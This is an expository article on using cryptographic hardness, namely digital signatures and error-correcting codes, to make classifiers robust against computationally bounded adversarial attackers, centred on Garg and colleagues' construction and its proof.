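# Computational hardness as a defence against adversarial examples

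## Adversarial examples, bounded attackers and digital signatures

A classifier is a function that gives each input, such as a photograph or a file, a label from a fixed set, and a learning algorithm usually builds it from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Changes too small to see on a screen are enough to make many trained neural networks mislabel an image. Most provable defences are meant to guarantee that no adversarial example exists near a given input. A weaker aim, borrowed from cryptography, is to let adversarial examples exist but make them infeasible to find. Digital signatures are secure in this sense, because forged signatures exist as strings of bits but nobody can compute them in a reasonable time.

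### Risk, budgets and distances

A classifier h receives inputs x with labels y, where the pairs (x, y) are drawn from a distribution D. The risk of h is its error rate with no attacker present, Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. An attacker replaces x with a changed input x′. The perturbation budget is the maximum allowed distance between x and x′, measured by a stated metric. It is a proxy for the requirement that x′ still pass for the original.

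Four distances come up repeatedly. As an example, x = (10, 20, 30, 40) and x′ = (13, 20, 26, 40) differ in two coordinates. The first is 3 higher in x′, and the third is 4 lower.

- Hamming (L0) distance counts the coordinates that differ: 2.
- L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 4.

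The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on the distance metric. Brightening each of 10,000 pixels by one step gives an L-infinity distance of 1 and a Hamming distance of 10,000. Changing one pixel by 200 steps gives an L-infinity distance of 200 and a Hamming distance of 1. Research on certified defences has mostly used L2 distance, whereas the main theorems on computational hardness use Hamming distance, so their results are not directly comparable.

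### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Defences without proofs have a poor record. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe how defences repeatedly hold against known attacks and then weaken under stronger or merely better-tuned ones. Certified defences instead compute a radius around each input within which the label provably cannot change.

One family of methods gets this radius from a limit on the network's sensitivity. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r moves the network's vector of scores by at most L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by M, then no change of L2 length up to M/(L√2) can alter the label. With L = 1, a top score of 0.9 and a second score of 0.2, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. Exact verification instead encodes the whole network as a system of constraints, but for common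 networks this problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results in its own comparison of Lipschitz-based networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, its largest network, trained with extra, artificially generated images, labels 92.7% of test images correctly. For 81.7% of test images, the label is both correct and certified to an L2 radius of 36/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand categories, the figures are 57.0% and 41.2% at the same radius, and 41.0% and 22.4% at radius 1.

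These guarantees are real but cover only small regions. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, so it does not cover changing even one colour value from 0 to 1, which is a Hamming distance of 1. To convert the radius to L-infinity, the rule in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the square root of the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the result is roughly 0.0025, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

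Cullen and colleagues also object to how researchers present certificates. A certificate shows that the label is stable, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. Brau and colleagues essentially agree, noting that where a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

A certificate of this kind rules out every label-changing input within the radius, however hard that input would be to find. It therefore holds against an unbounded attacker, who has the same perturbation budget but unlimited computation. A defender may not need a guarantee this strong. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) suggests that certificates aimed only at attackers with limited computation might give better bounds for existing methods.

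### Why some distributions make this impossible

For certain distributions of inputs, no classifier that makes a constant fraction of errors can achieve the usual aim. This follows from concentration of measure, a geometric fact about high-dimensional spaces. A space is concentrated if, for every set holding at least half of the probability, most inputs lie close to that set. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) used this to prove a general theorem about classifiers in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*.

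Their argument starts from the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels. Let it have probability 1/100. At least half of all inputs must then lie close to it. If fewer did, the remaining inputs would form a set with more than half of the probability and the whole error region would lie far from that set, but concentration leaves much less than 1/100 for anything so far away. Now apply the property again, to the half that lies close. Most inputs are near that half, and so most inputs are within a slightly larger distance of the error region. An attacker can push a typical input into it with a small change. ("Wrong" here means wrong for the true label of the changed input, which for pictures normally equals the label of the original.)

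For example, let an input be 10,000 independent fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the classifier errs exactly on the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which are about 1% of all strings. An attacker can move a string with 5,000 ones into this error region by changing 117 bits, and can move about 99% of all strings into it by changing at most 233 bits, or 2.3% of the input. A differently shaped error region of the same probability would not help the defender, because this shape leaves the fewest inputs within any given number of changes.

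Many familiar spaces behave in the same way. In a normal Lévy family of dimension n, expanding a set of probability one half by a distance b covers at least 1 − k₁·exp(−k₂b²/n) of the space, for constants k₁ and k₂. Expanding the set by a few multiples of √n therefore covers almost the whole space. Examples include the uniform distribution on a sphere and the standard Gaussian, suitably scaled, and every product distribution (one with independent coordinates) under Hamming distance.

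It is much less clear whether photographs belong here, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets, and the results suggest that it is not the only reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists under L2 distance, then at least one class must put a large probability on a set of small volume. (The paper also calls such data "concentrated", but in a different sense.) People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which is some reason to think that a robust classifier for images exists. The impossibility theorems are best read as results about particular mathematical distributions, and they do not settle the case of images.

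### Existing and being findable

The concentration argument shows that an adversarial example lies nearby, but not how to find it. In the coin-flip case, the attacker can simply turn ones into zeros. If the error region has no visible pattern, the attacker might have to search, and there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose which 100 of 10,000 coordinates to change.

Cryptography relies on this difference between what exists and what can be found. Suppose two people encrypt a long message with a 128-bit key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and because the message is much longer than the key, almost certainly only one yields readable text. Every scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key can be broken this way. But at a billion billion keys per second, the search would take about ten trillion years, so users accept the scheme.

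In 2018 several researchers asked whether classifiers could have the same kind of protection, withstanding every attacker with realistic computing power even where an unbounded attacker would succeed. Garg and colleagues trace the question to talks that Aleksander Madry and Shafi Goldwasser gave in August of that year, and to a paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* That paper proves that limits on computing power give no such protection in one large class of problems, because fast attacks work whenever the coordinates are independent and the distance is Hamming, though readers have sometimes taken its title to announce a defence. A year later, Garg and colleagues presented a defence that attaches digital signatures to the inputs.

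### The vocabulary of hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. For n = 100, a running time of n³ means a million steps, while 2ⁿ means more than 10³⁰. A bounded attacker can run only polynomial-time algorithms. The definition describes how running time grows with n, so it applies to a family of problems of increasing size and has no direct meaning for a single network with a fixed number of inputs.

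A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and the inverse of every other fixed power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers chose this threshold because an attacker who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x of length n, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but their existence is close to the weakest assumption that cryptographers make, because so many cryptographic tasks would be impossible without them.

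Security proofs in this field are conditional and work by reduction. The prover shows how to convert any successful attacker on the new system into an algorithm that breaks the underlying assumption, with only polynomial extra work. If the assumption holds, no such attacker exists. Garg and colleagues show that anyone who could reliably find adversarial examples for their classifier in polynomial time could also forge signatures.

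### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a short string that vouches for a message. (Antivirus engineers use "signature" for a byte pattern that identifies malware, which is unrelated.) A signature scheme consists of three polynomial-time algorithms:

- Key generation takes a security parameter λ, which sets the level of difficulty, and produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
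- Signing takes the signing key and a message m and produces a signature σ.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

Verification must always accept an honestly made signature. The security requirement, unforgeability, is defined by a game. A challenger generates the two keys and gives the attacker the verification key. The attacker picks a message m, receives a valid signature on it, and then outputs a pair (m′, σ′). The attacker wins if m′ differs from m and verification accepts the pair. The scheme is unforgeable if every bounded attacker wins with negligible probability.

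This game defines a one-time signature scheme because the attacker sees only one signature. Ordinary schemes must stay secure after the attacker has seen signatures on many messages of his choice. One-time security is enough if each key pair signs only one message, and Garg and colleagues ensure this by drawing a new pair for each input.

An unbounded attacker always wins the game by trying every possible string until verification accepts one. But when the signature is part of a classifier's input, replacing it uses up some of the perturbation budget. If overwriting a very long signature exceeded that budget, the unbounded attacker would fail too, and computing power would make no difference. To separate the two attackers, Garg and colleagues therefore need signatures of only polylogarithmic length, that is, a fixed power of log n. For n = 1,000,000, the square of the base-2 logarithm is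 about 400, a tiny part of the input. There are still about 2⁴⁰⁰ candidate strings, and in general 2 to the power (log n)² grows faster than any polynomial. The known construction of such short signatures requires one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert, which is more than the ordinary definition demands.

### Error-correcting codes

If the input also contains the verification key, an attacker could try to replace it with their own. Garg and colleagues prevent this with an error-correcting code, which encodes a message so that it can be recovered after a limited number of changes.

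The simplest error-correcting code is the repetition code. It can, for example, write every bit five times, so that 10 becomes 1111100000, and decode each block of five by majority. A block then decodes correctly unless at least three of its bits are changed. The code rate is the length of the message divided by the length of its encoding, here 1/5. The error rate is the fraction of the encoding that an attacker may change, anywhere, without affecting the decoded message. For a one-bit message it is 2/5. A 100-bit message has a 500-bit encoding, but three changes to one block still corrupt it, so the error rate is only 2/500, or 0.4%, and it keeps falling as messages get longer. Better codes spread each message bit across the whole encoding and keep both rates above a fixed constant at every length. With such a code, an attacker must change at least a constant fraction of the key's encoding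 to swap the key.

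## Robustness defined as a game between a challenger and an attacker

Cryptographers usually define security by a game between a challenger and an attacker, as with the unforgeability of signatures. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, formally describes a game as a randomised algorithm that outputs true or false, so an attacker's success has a definite probability. Garg and colleagues define robust classification with such a game, which makes "infeasible to find" precise enough to use in proofs.

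### The rules

The game is set in a classification problem, which consists of a set of possible inputs of length n, a set of labels, a distribution D over labelled inputs and a set of classifiers. It also needs a learning algorithm L, a number m of training examples and a perturbation budget b, all of which may depend on n. The game then has three steps:

1. The challenger draws m independent labelled examples from D and runs L on them to get a classifier h.
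2. The challenger draws a new test example (x, y) from D and sends the attacker both the input x and its label y.
3. The attacker may query h on any inputs and draw more examples from D, and then outputs an input x′.

If x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins only when all three of these conditions hold:

- The Hamming distance between x and x′ is at most b.
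- h(x′) ≠ y, so the output differs from the label of the original input.
- h(x′) ≠ ★, where ★ is the reject symbol, a special output by which a classifier reports tampering and gives no label.

The attacker knows x, y and b and can query h, so it can check whether any candidate is an adversarial example before submitting it. The only difficulty is therefore finding one.

The probability of winning is an average over the training examples, the test example and any random choices by L and the attacker, whereas a certificate covers the neighbourhood of one particular input.

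### Why unchanged inputs have their own rule

The separate rule for x′ = x is needed because the classifier may reject inputs. Rejecting an unchanged input counts as an error under the ordinary risk, Pr[h(x) ≠ y], because ★ is never a correct label. But when the attacker has changed the input, a rejection means the classifier has detected the change, so the attacker should lose.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of untouched inputs and rejects another 3%, so its ordinary risk is 5%. If the three conditions applied to every x′, an attacker who always returned x unchanged would win only 2% of the time. No attacker would win against a classifier that rejected everything, although its ordinary risk would be 100%. Adversarial risk could then be lower than ordinary risk, which Garg and colleagues consider counterintuitive. With the separate rule, the attacker who changes nothing wins 5% of the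 time in the example, and no classifier can lower its adversarial risk by rejecting untouched inputs.

### One formula for three kinds of risk

The adversarial risk of a learning algorithm L against a class 𝒜 of attackers is the highest winning probability that any attacker in the class can reach (strictly, the supremum):

AdvRisk(L; 𝒜) = sup over A in 𝒜 of Pr[A wins].

The choice of 𝒜 determines which kind of risk the formula measures.

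- If 𝒜 contains only the trivial attacker who returns x′ = x, the result is the ordinary risk.
- If 𝒜 contains every attacker with budget b, however much computation they use, the result is the information-theoretic risk, written here as AdvRisk(L; b).
- If 𝒜 contains only the attackers with budget b that are circuits of size at most s, the result is AdvRisk(L; b, s). A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its size, the number of gates, measures how much computation the attacker can do.

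Returning x unchanged takes almost no computation, so the trivial attacker belongs to all three classes. Therefore

ordinary risk ≤ AdvRisk(L; b, s) ≤ AdvRisk(L; b).

Computational hardness helps the defender only if there is a gap between the second and third quantities. The coin-flip example has no such gap, because turning ones into zeros takes hardly any computation. (That example uses a variant of the second winning condition, discussed below.)

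Garg and colleagues call L a computationally robust learner with risk at most R(n), against attackers with budget b(n), if for every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk(L; b, s) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

The definition quantifies over the attacker's size limit s(n) before the negligible function, so the function may depend on the limit. A larger attacker may therefore have a somewhat better chance, as long as the extra chance remains negligible. Such an allowance is hard to avoid in a cryptographic proof. For example, if a valid signature has 400 bits, an attacker can guess it with probability at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is greater than zero.

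The definition is asymptotic, like polynomial time itself, so it guarantees little at any particular size. An attacker who takes n¹⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for n = 50 that is about 10¹⁷ steps. This is enough to try all 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits, so the polynomial bound is effectively no restriction at that size. Garg and colleagues therefore also allow a concrete version, which fixes the attacker's size and requires AdvRisk(L; b, s) ≤ R with no negligible term. A claim about a deployed system would have to take this form, for example that no circuit of 2⁸⁰ gates wins more than 3% of games.

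Both definitions also apply to a single classifier h, treated as a learning algorithm that always outputs h. For a real learning algorithm, averaging over training sets can give very different behaviours the same risk. An algorithm with an adversarial risk of 10% might always produce a classifier that attackers beat a tenth of the time, or it might produce a perfectly robust classifier in nine training runs out of ten and a useless one in the tenth. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory, separates these cases. Under a PAC-style definition, L must output a classifier with computational risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training run.

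### Which label the output should match

The second winning condition compares h(x′) with y, the label of the original input. Other researchers have compared it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three criteria, writing c for the function that gives every input its true label:

- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the output differs from the original input's true label.
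- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the output differs from the changed input's own true label.
- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the output differs from the classifier's earlier prediction.

A toy message filter shows how they differ. Each message has three bits, which record whether it contains a link, whether it asks for a password and whether the sender is unknown. A message is truly phishing when the first two bits are 1. The classifier has learned too narrow a rule and outputs "phishing" only when all three bits are 1. The attacker may change one bit.

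| Original → changed | True label of changed message | Classifier's output | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 → 110 | phishing | harmless | success | success | success |
| 111 → 011 | harmless | harmless | success | no | success |
| 010 → 110 | phishing | harmless | no | success | no |
| 110 → 111 | phishing | phishing | no | no | success |

In the first row, the attacker disguises a phishing message by sending it from a known address. This is an ordinary adversarial example and a success under all three criteria. In the second row, the attacker removes the link, which makes the message harmless. The classifier labels the new message correctly, but the attack still succeeds under two of the criteria. The third row is arguably the most worrying for a mail provider. The attacker adds a link to a harmless password request, and the classifier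 lets the resulting phishing message through. This is a success only under the error-region criterion. In the last row, the change corrects a mistake the classifier had already made, but it is still a successful attack under the prediction-change criterion.

Two assumptions remove these differences. If the classifier labels the original input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and prediction-change criteria agree. If no change within the budget alters the true label, then c(x) = c(x′), and the corrupted-instance and error-region criteria agree. All three criteria agree when both assumptions hold, as with a correctly classified photograph that looks the same to people after the change.

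Without these assumptions the gap can be large even for a classifier that is almost always right. Diochnos and colleagues ran experiments on random 100-bit strings, where the true label is 1 when every bit in a hidden set is 1. Their first learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement whenever a training example with label 1 violates it. If the hidden set has 20 or more bits, examples with label 1 are so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never include one. The algorithm then keeps its initial rule and outputs 0 on practically every string, with an average error below 1 in 10,000.

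These experiments measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must change. For a hidden set of 20 bits, this average was about 50 under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change criteria but only about 10 under the error-region criterion. The classifier outputs 1 only if the attacker turns every zero in the string into a one, and a random string has about 50 zeros. However, the attacker can make the classifier wrong by changing just the roughly 10 zeros inside the hidden set, because the true label is then 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. A second learning algorithm, which produces much shorter rules, gave almost the same value under all three criteria for hidden sets of this size, so the gap depends on the learner as well as the problem.

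Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error region should be the default criterion, partly because it gives a classifier that is right on every input an adversarial risk of zero. Under the other two criteria, the same classifier's risk can be high. Garg and colleagues use the corrupted-instance criterion instead, arguing that the two criteria are equivalent for inputs such as images or voice, where small changes do not alter the true label. The corrupted-instance criterion is also easier to apply, because the challenger already knows y and does not need the true label of an input the attacker creates.

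### What the attacker can see

By default, the attacker has black-box access to the classifier, meaning it can submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also receives the classifier's full description, such as the weights of a neural network. Anyone with this description can compute the classifier's output on any input, so a proof of robustness against white-box attackers also applies to black-box attackers, but the converse does not hold in general.

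For simple classifiers, black-box access can be as useful to an attacker as seeing the model itself. In the 100-bit experiment, an attacker can submit the 100 strings that contain a single zero. The classifier outputs 0 exactly when the zero falls on a bit that its rule requires, so 100 queries reveal the whole rule. A large neural network is harder to recover from queries, but a defence that is secure only under black-box access still depends on keeping the model secret.

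The attacker's access to data also matters. Garg and colleagues let the attacker draw fresh examples from D, and note that a large enough pool of collected data would serve the same purpose. A stronger attacker could also query the true labelling function c. Such queries make most sense under the error-region criterion, where the attacker needs c(x′) to know whether an attempt has succeeded. For photographs, querying c would mean asking a person to label each candidate.

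### Checking a claimed attack

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed judging security assumptions partly by how easily a false one can be refuted. Garg and colleagues point out that computational robustness is falsifiable in his sense. Someone who claims to have broken the defence can prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R(n) allows. This works if L runs in polynomial time and D can be sampled in polynomial time, because the challenger can then carry out every step efficiently. For images, the sampler could be a generative model that picks a label and then produces a matching picture.

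Suppose a defender claims a risk of at most 1%, an attacker claims to win 10% of games, and they play 1,000 independent games. If the defender is right, the attacker should win at most about 10. About 100 wins would show that the defender's claim is false. Checking each game takes one evaluation of h, one comparison with y and a count of the changed coordinates. Testing a claim about a fixed classifier requires only new test examples, but testing a claim about a learning algorithm also requires a new training run for each game, which would take a lot of computation for a large network.

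The error-region criterion is harder to check in this way because the challenger needs c(x′) for every submission, and there may be no efficient way to compute it. Under either criterion, the test can only refute a claim of robustness, because a better attacker may exist even if all the known ones lose. The definition is therefore most useful together with a proof by reduction.

A claim of computational robustness allows attackers to find a few adversarial examples, so a single example does not refute it, though one would refute a certificate that covered the original input.

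### Attackers outside the game

The challenger picks the test input at random, which favours the defender. If the computational risk is 1%, an attacker may always succeed on a fixed 1% of inputs. Someone who can choose which input to alter, such as a malware author with thousands of candidate files, would look for those inputs. The training examples are also unaltered draws from D, so the game does not cover attackers who tamper with the training data.

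A later definition, from *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), drops the perturbation budget. The defender publishes a classifier and a rule that flags suspicious inputs, keeping secret only a string that the rule uses. The attacker sees the classifier and the rule, then sends a batch of inputs, which need not resemble real ones. The defence succeeds if, against every attacker of limited size, either the classifier labels most of the batch correctly or the rule flags the batch at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. Flags and labels count separately, so a flagged input with a wrong label is still an error.

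Neither definition penalises the defender for rejections that an attacker provokes. In the model of Gluch and colleagues, an attacker whose inputs are flagged unusually often has failed, because the flags reveal the attack. Under the rules of Garg and colleagues, an attacker cannot win by getting altered inputs rejected. A classifier that rejects every altered input has an adversarial risk equal to its ordinary risk, even if an attacker can prevent any honest input from getting a label by changing a single bit. This can be a problem for a system whose users depend on an answer.

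## The case for hardness: signing each input and rejecting forgeries

Garg and colleagues turn almost any vulnerable classifier into one whose risk is much lower against computationally bounded attackers than against unbounded ones. They leave the original classifier unchanged and add a check. Every genuine input carries a digital signature, and the new classifier gives a label only if the signature is valid. Anyone who alters the input needs a new signature, which only an unbounded attacker can find.

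Let Q be the original classification problem, with d-bit inputs drawn from a distribution D, and let h be a classifier for Q with ordinary risk α. Suppose an attacker with unlimited computation, who may change up to b bits of an input, wins against h with a much larger probability β. For example, h might mislabel 2% of untouched images, while such an attacker with b = 20 wins 95% of games. The aim is to construct a related problem on which computationally bounded attackers win only 2% of games but unbounded attackers still win 95%.

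### One key pair for the whole problem

The simplest version uses one signing key and one verification key. Each genuine input of the new problem consists of an image x and a signature σ on x, and it has the same label as x. The new classifier uses the verification key to check σ, then outputs h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x and the reject symbol ★ otherwise.

An attacker gains nothing by changing only the signature, because the classifier either rejects the new string or accepts it and still outputs h(x). Changing x to x′ requires forging a signature on x′, which a computationally bounded attacker almost never manages. An unbounded attacker can find an adversarial example x′ for h and then try every string of the right length until one verifies.

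This version has two defects as a learning problem. A learning algorithm is supposed to work from labelled examples alone, but these examples do not contain the verification key, and without it the learner cannot feasibly build the classifier just described. Supplying the key separately would break the requirement to learn from examples alone. Garg and colleagues point out that a learner allowed extra information could simply be given the description of a robust classifier, which would make the task trivial.

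The other defect is that only the holder of the secret signing key can sample from the distribution, whereas the robustness game gives the attacker fresh samples. The key holder could supply them on request, but an attacker could then collect many signed images, look for one that is close to x and gets a different label, and submit it with its own genuine signature, without forging anything. Such a match would be very rare among large photographs but common if the inputs were only ten bits long.

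### A fresh key pair for every input

Garg and colleagues repair both defects by generating a new key pair for every example and including the verification key in the input. The classifier reads the key from the input, so the learner needs no extra information. Anyone who can sample from Q can also generate keys and sign, so they can sample from the new problem too. Each signing key signs only one image, and the attacker never sees the signing key.

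However, an attacker could now generate their own key pair, write its verification key into the input, change x to x′ and sign x′ correctly, and the classifier would accept the result. Replacing a 256-bit key would take at most 256 changes.

The error-correcting code means that an attacker must change many symbols of the input to make this swap. The input contains the verification key vk only in encoded form, written [vk], and the classifier decodes it before checking the signature.

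This is the full scheme, called Construction 7 in the preprint and Construction 5 in the published version by Garg and colleagues. Let n be the length of the encoded key, and let cr and er be the code rate and error rate, both constants. The sampler produces an example in five steps:

1. Draw a labelled image (x, y) from D.
2. Generate a signing key sk and a verification key vk, where vk has cr·n bits.
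3. Compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, x), which has ℓ(n) bits.
4. Compute [vk] = Encode(vk), which has n bits.
5. Output the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.

The whole input has d + ℓ(n) + n bits. The new classifier takes an image x, a signature σ and an encoded key c:

h_n(x, σ, c) = h(x) if Verify(Decode(c), x, σ) accepts, and ★ otherwise.

The classifier contains no secrets, so the defence also holds under white-box access, where an attacker knows the weights of h, the signature scheme and the code. The defence does not require retraining h, and it does not reduce accuracy on genuine inputs, because a correctly generated signature always passes verification. A learner for Q can be converted into a learner for the new problem by training it on the image part of each example and adding the signature check.

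### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 8 of the preprint, which is Theorem 6 in the published version, gives one bound for each kind of attacker.

- **Bounded attackers:** for every polynomial size limit s(n), there is a negligible function such that AdvRisk(h_n; er·n, s) ≤ α + negl(n).
- **Unbounded attackers:** AdvRisk(h_n; b + ℓ(n)) ≥ AdvRisk(h; b).

A computationally bounded attacker who can make er·n changes can therefore do almost no better than return the input unchanged. An attacker with unbounded computation needs only ℓ(n) more changes against h_n than against h, because the signature is the only additional part they have to change.

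The problem Q stays fixed as n grows, so d and b are constants. The signature length ℓ(n) is polylogarithmic, so b + ℓ(n) is too, whereas er·n grows in proportion to n. Most of this growth comes from the encoded key, which eventually makes up nearly all of the input. The theorem's budget is linear in the length of the encoding, so it is a poor guide to the fraction of the image an attacker may change.

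Once er·n exceeds d + ℓ(n), though, a bounded attacker can rewrite the entire image and signature and still fail. Suppose the attacker replaces a signed picture of a cat with one of a dog. The answer "dog" would be correct for the new picture, but only the original label counts as correct in the game, so the attack would succeed if the classifier gave that answer. The classifier instead rejects the picture because nobody signed it. Except with negligible probability, any label h_n gives is h's label for the image that was signed, but h_n does not make h any better at recognising altered images.

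Garg and colleagues say that before this result there was no provable evidence that computational hardness could help robust learning. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already proved that fast attacks exist when the coordinates are independent. The theorem is consistent with their result because the signature in Construction 7 depends on both the image and the key, which makes the coordinates far from independent.

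The construction is arguably artificial, since it modifies the problem to suit the defence. Garg and colleagues accept that they have shown only that such a problem exists. But they argue that a high-dimensional input can be altered in exponentially many ways, so computationally bounded and unbounded searches could differ greatly on natural problems too. This is a reason to look for such a gap, but it is not evidence that image classification has one. Using the construction on images would also require someone to sign them.

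### The proof

An honest signature always verifies, so h_n gives every genuine input the label h(x), and its ordinary risk is α.

Now let A be a bounded attacker with budget er·n. A receives a genuine input (x, σ, [vk]) and its label y, and wins with the output (x′, σ′, c′). A has changed at most er·n bits in total, so c′ differs from [vk] in at most er·n places and still decodes to vk. The classifier did not reject, so σ′ must be a valid signature on x′ under vk. There are two cases:

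- If x′ = x, the classifier outputs h(x), and A wins only because h(x) ≠ y. This has probability at most α, whatever A does to the rest of the input.
- If x′ ≠ x, then A has found a valid signature on an image that the signer never signed. This is a forgery.

In the first case, A may have found a second valid signature on the same image. The definition of unforgeability allows this, because only a signature on a new message counts as a forgery. The second signature does no harm, since h ignores signatures.

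To bound the second case, the proof turns A into a forger F that plays the unforgeability game described earlier:

1. F receives vk from the challenger, draws a labelled image (x, y) from D and asks for a signature on x.
2. F encodes vk and runs A on (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.
3. When A queries the classifier, F computes h_n itself. When A asks for fresh examples, F draws images from D and signs them with new keys of its own.
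4. When A outputs (x′, σ′, c′), F outputs (x′, σ′).

The input and the answers that A receives have exactly the same distribution as in the robustness game, so A wins equally often. Whenever the second case occurs, F wins the unforgeability game. Adding the two cases gives

AdvRisk(h_n; er·n, s) ≤ α + Forge(s′),

where Forge(s′) is the highest probability with which any forger of size s′ wins, and s′ is only polynomially larger than s. The signature scheme is unforgeable, so Forge(s′) is negligible, which proves the bound.

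The inequality is also useful at a fixed size. If no forger of the relevant size succeeds with probability above one in a trillion, then no attacker of the corresponding size raises the risk more than one in a trillion above the ordinary risk. The reduction adds some computation but doesn't weaken the probability bound.

F must be able to evaluate h and sample from D efficiently. Garg and colleagues note that if it cannot, the proof needs the stronger assumption that the signatures stay secure even when the forger can query h and the sampler.

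The bound for unbounded attackers follows from an explicit attack. Given (x, σ, [vk]), the attacker finds the closest image x′ with h(x′) ≠ y, tries all 2^ℓ(n) possible signatures until one verifies for x′, and leaves [vk] unchanged. A valid signature must exist because the signer could have signed x′. If x′ is within b changes of x, the attack makes at most b + ℓ(n) changes, so it succeeds at least as often as the best attack on h with budget b.

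### Why the signatures can be one-time but should be short

F requests only one signature from the challenger, so the proof needs only one-time security. Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme shows why reusing a key would require stronger security. To sign a t-bit message, the signer first picks two random k-bit strings for each position, one for 0 and one for 1. The verification key contains the images of all 2t strings under a one-way function f. The signature reveals the string that matches the message bit at each position, and anyone can check it by applying f. To sign a different message, a forger would have to invert f for at least one position.

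A second signature under the same key can destroy this security. Signatures on the two-bit messages 00 and 11 together reveal all four strings, which is enough to sign 01 and 10 as well.

Lamport's signatures are also long. With k = 128, a signature on a 784-bit image takes 784 × 128 = 100,352 bits. Theorem 8 would still hold, but its second half would concern an unbounded attacker allowed more than 100,000 changes. The protection against bounded attackers does not depend on the signature length. Ordinary one-way functions are enough for that protection alone, because John Rompel proved in 1990 that they suffice for secure signatures.

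To shorten the signatures, Garg and colleagues suggest hashing the image down to a polylogarithmic number of bits and signing the hash. The hash function must make it infeasible to find another image with the same hash as the signed one. They also choose a much smaller security parameter than usual, which in Lamport's scheme would mean a smaller k.

The one-way function must be exponentially hard to invert because the security parameter is smaller. Suppose k = (log n)², with logarithms to base 2. An attacker may take nᶜ steps for any constant c, and nᶜ = 2^(c·log n) = 2^(c·√k), which grows faster than any polynomial in k. The ordinary assumption rules out only attackers that run in time polynomial in k, so it does not rule out this one.

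Suppose instead that inverting f takes 2^(δk) steps for some constant δ > 0. The attacker then needs n^(δ·log n) steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. For example, let n = 2²⁰, or about a million, so that k = 400, and let δ = 1/2. Inverting f then takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, but an attacker limited to n⁵ steps can take only 2¹⁰⁰.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An image has 784 bits, one for each black or white pixel, and an attacker who changes 20 of them can fool h on most images. The signature has 512 bits. The verification key has 256 bits and is encoded in 10,000 bits, and the decoder can correct errors in any 1,000 of them. The whole input consists of the image, the signature and the encoded key, so it has 784 + 512 + 10,000 = 11,296 bits, and the image is about 7% of it.

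The key and signature sizes match those of Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Ed25519's security depends on a more specific assumption than the existence of one-way functions, and the fastest known way to forge a signature takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

| Attack | Bits changed | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 20 image bits, keep the signature | 20 | easy | ★ |
| Replace the whole image, keep the signature | up to 784 | easy | ★ |
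| Change 20 image bits and forge a signature | up to 532 | infeasible | wrong label |
| Change 20 image bits, insert a new key and sign | about 4,500 | easy | wrong label |

An unbounded attacker needs at most 20 + 512 = 532 changes, or 4.7% of the input. A bounded attacker fails even with 1,000 changes. That is enough to replace the whole image and alter 216 other bits, but the decoder still recovers the original key, and the attacker has no valid signature for the new image. So if attackers are allowed 532 to 1,000 changes, their success depends on computing power.

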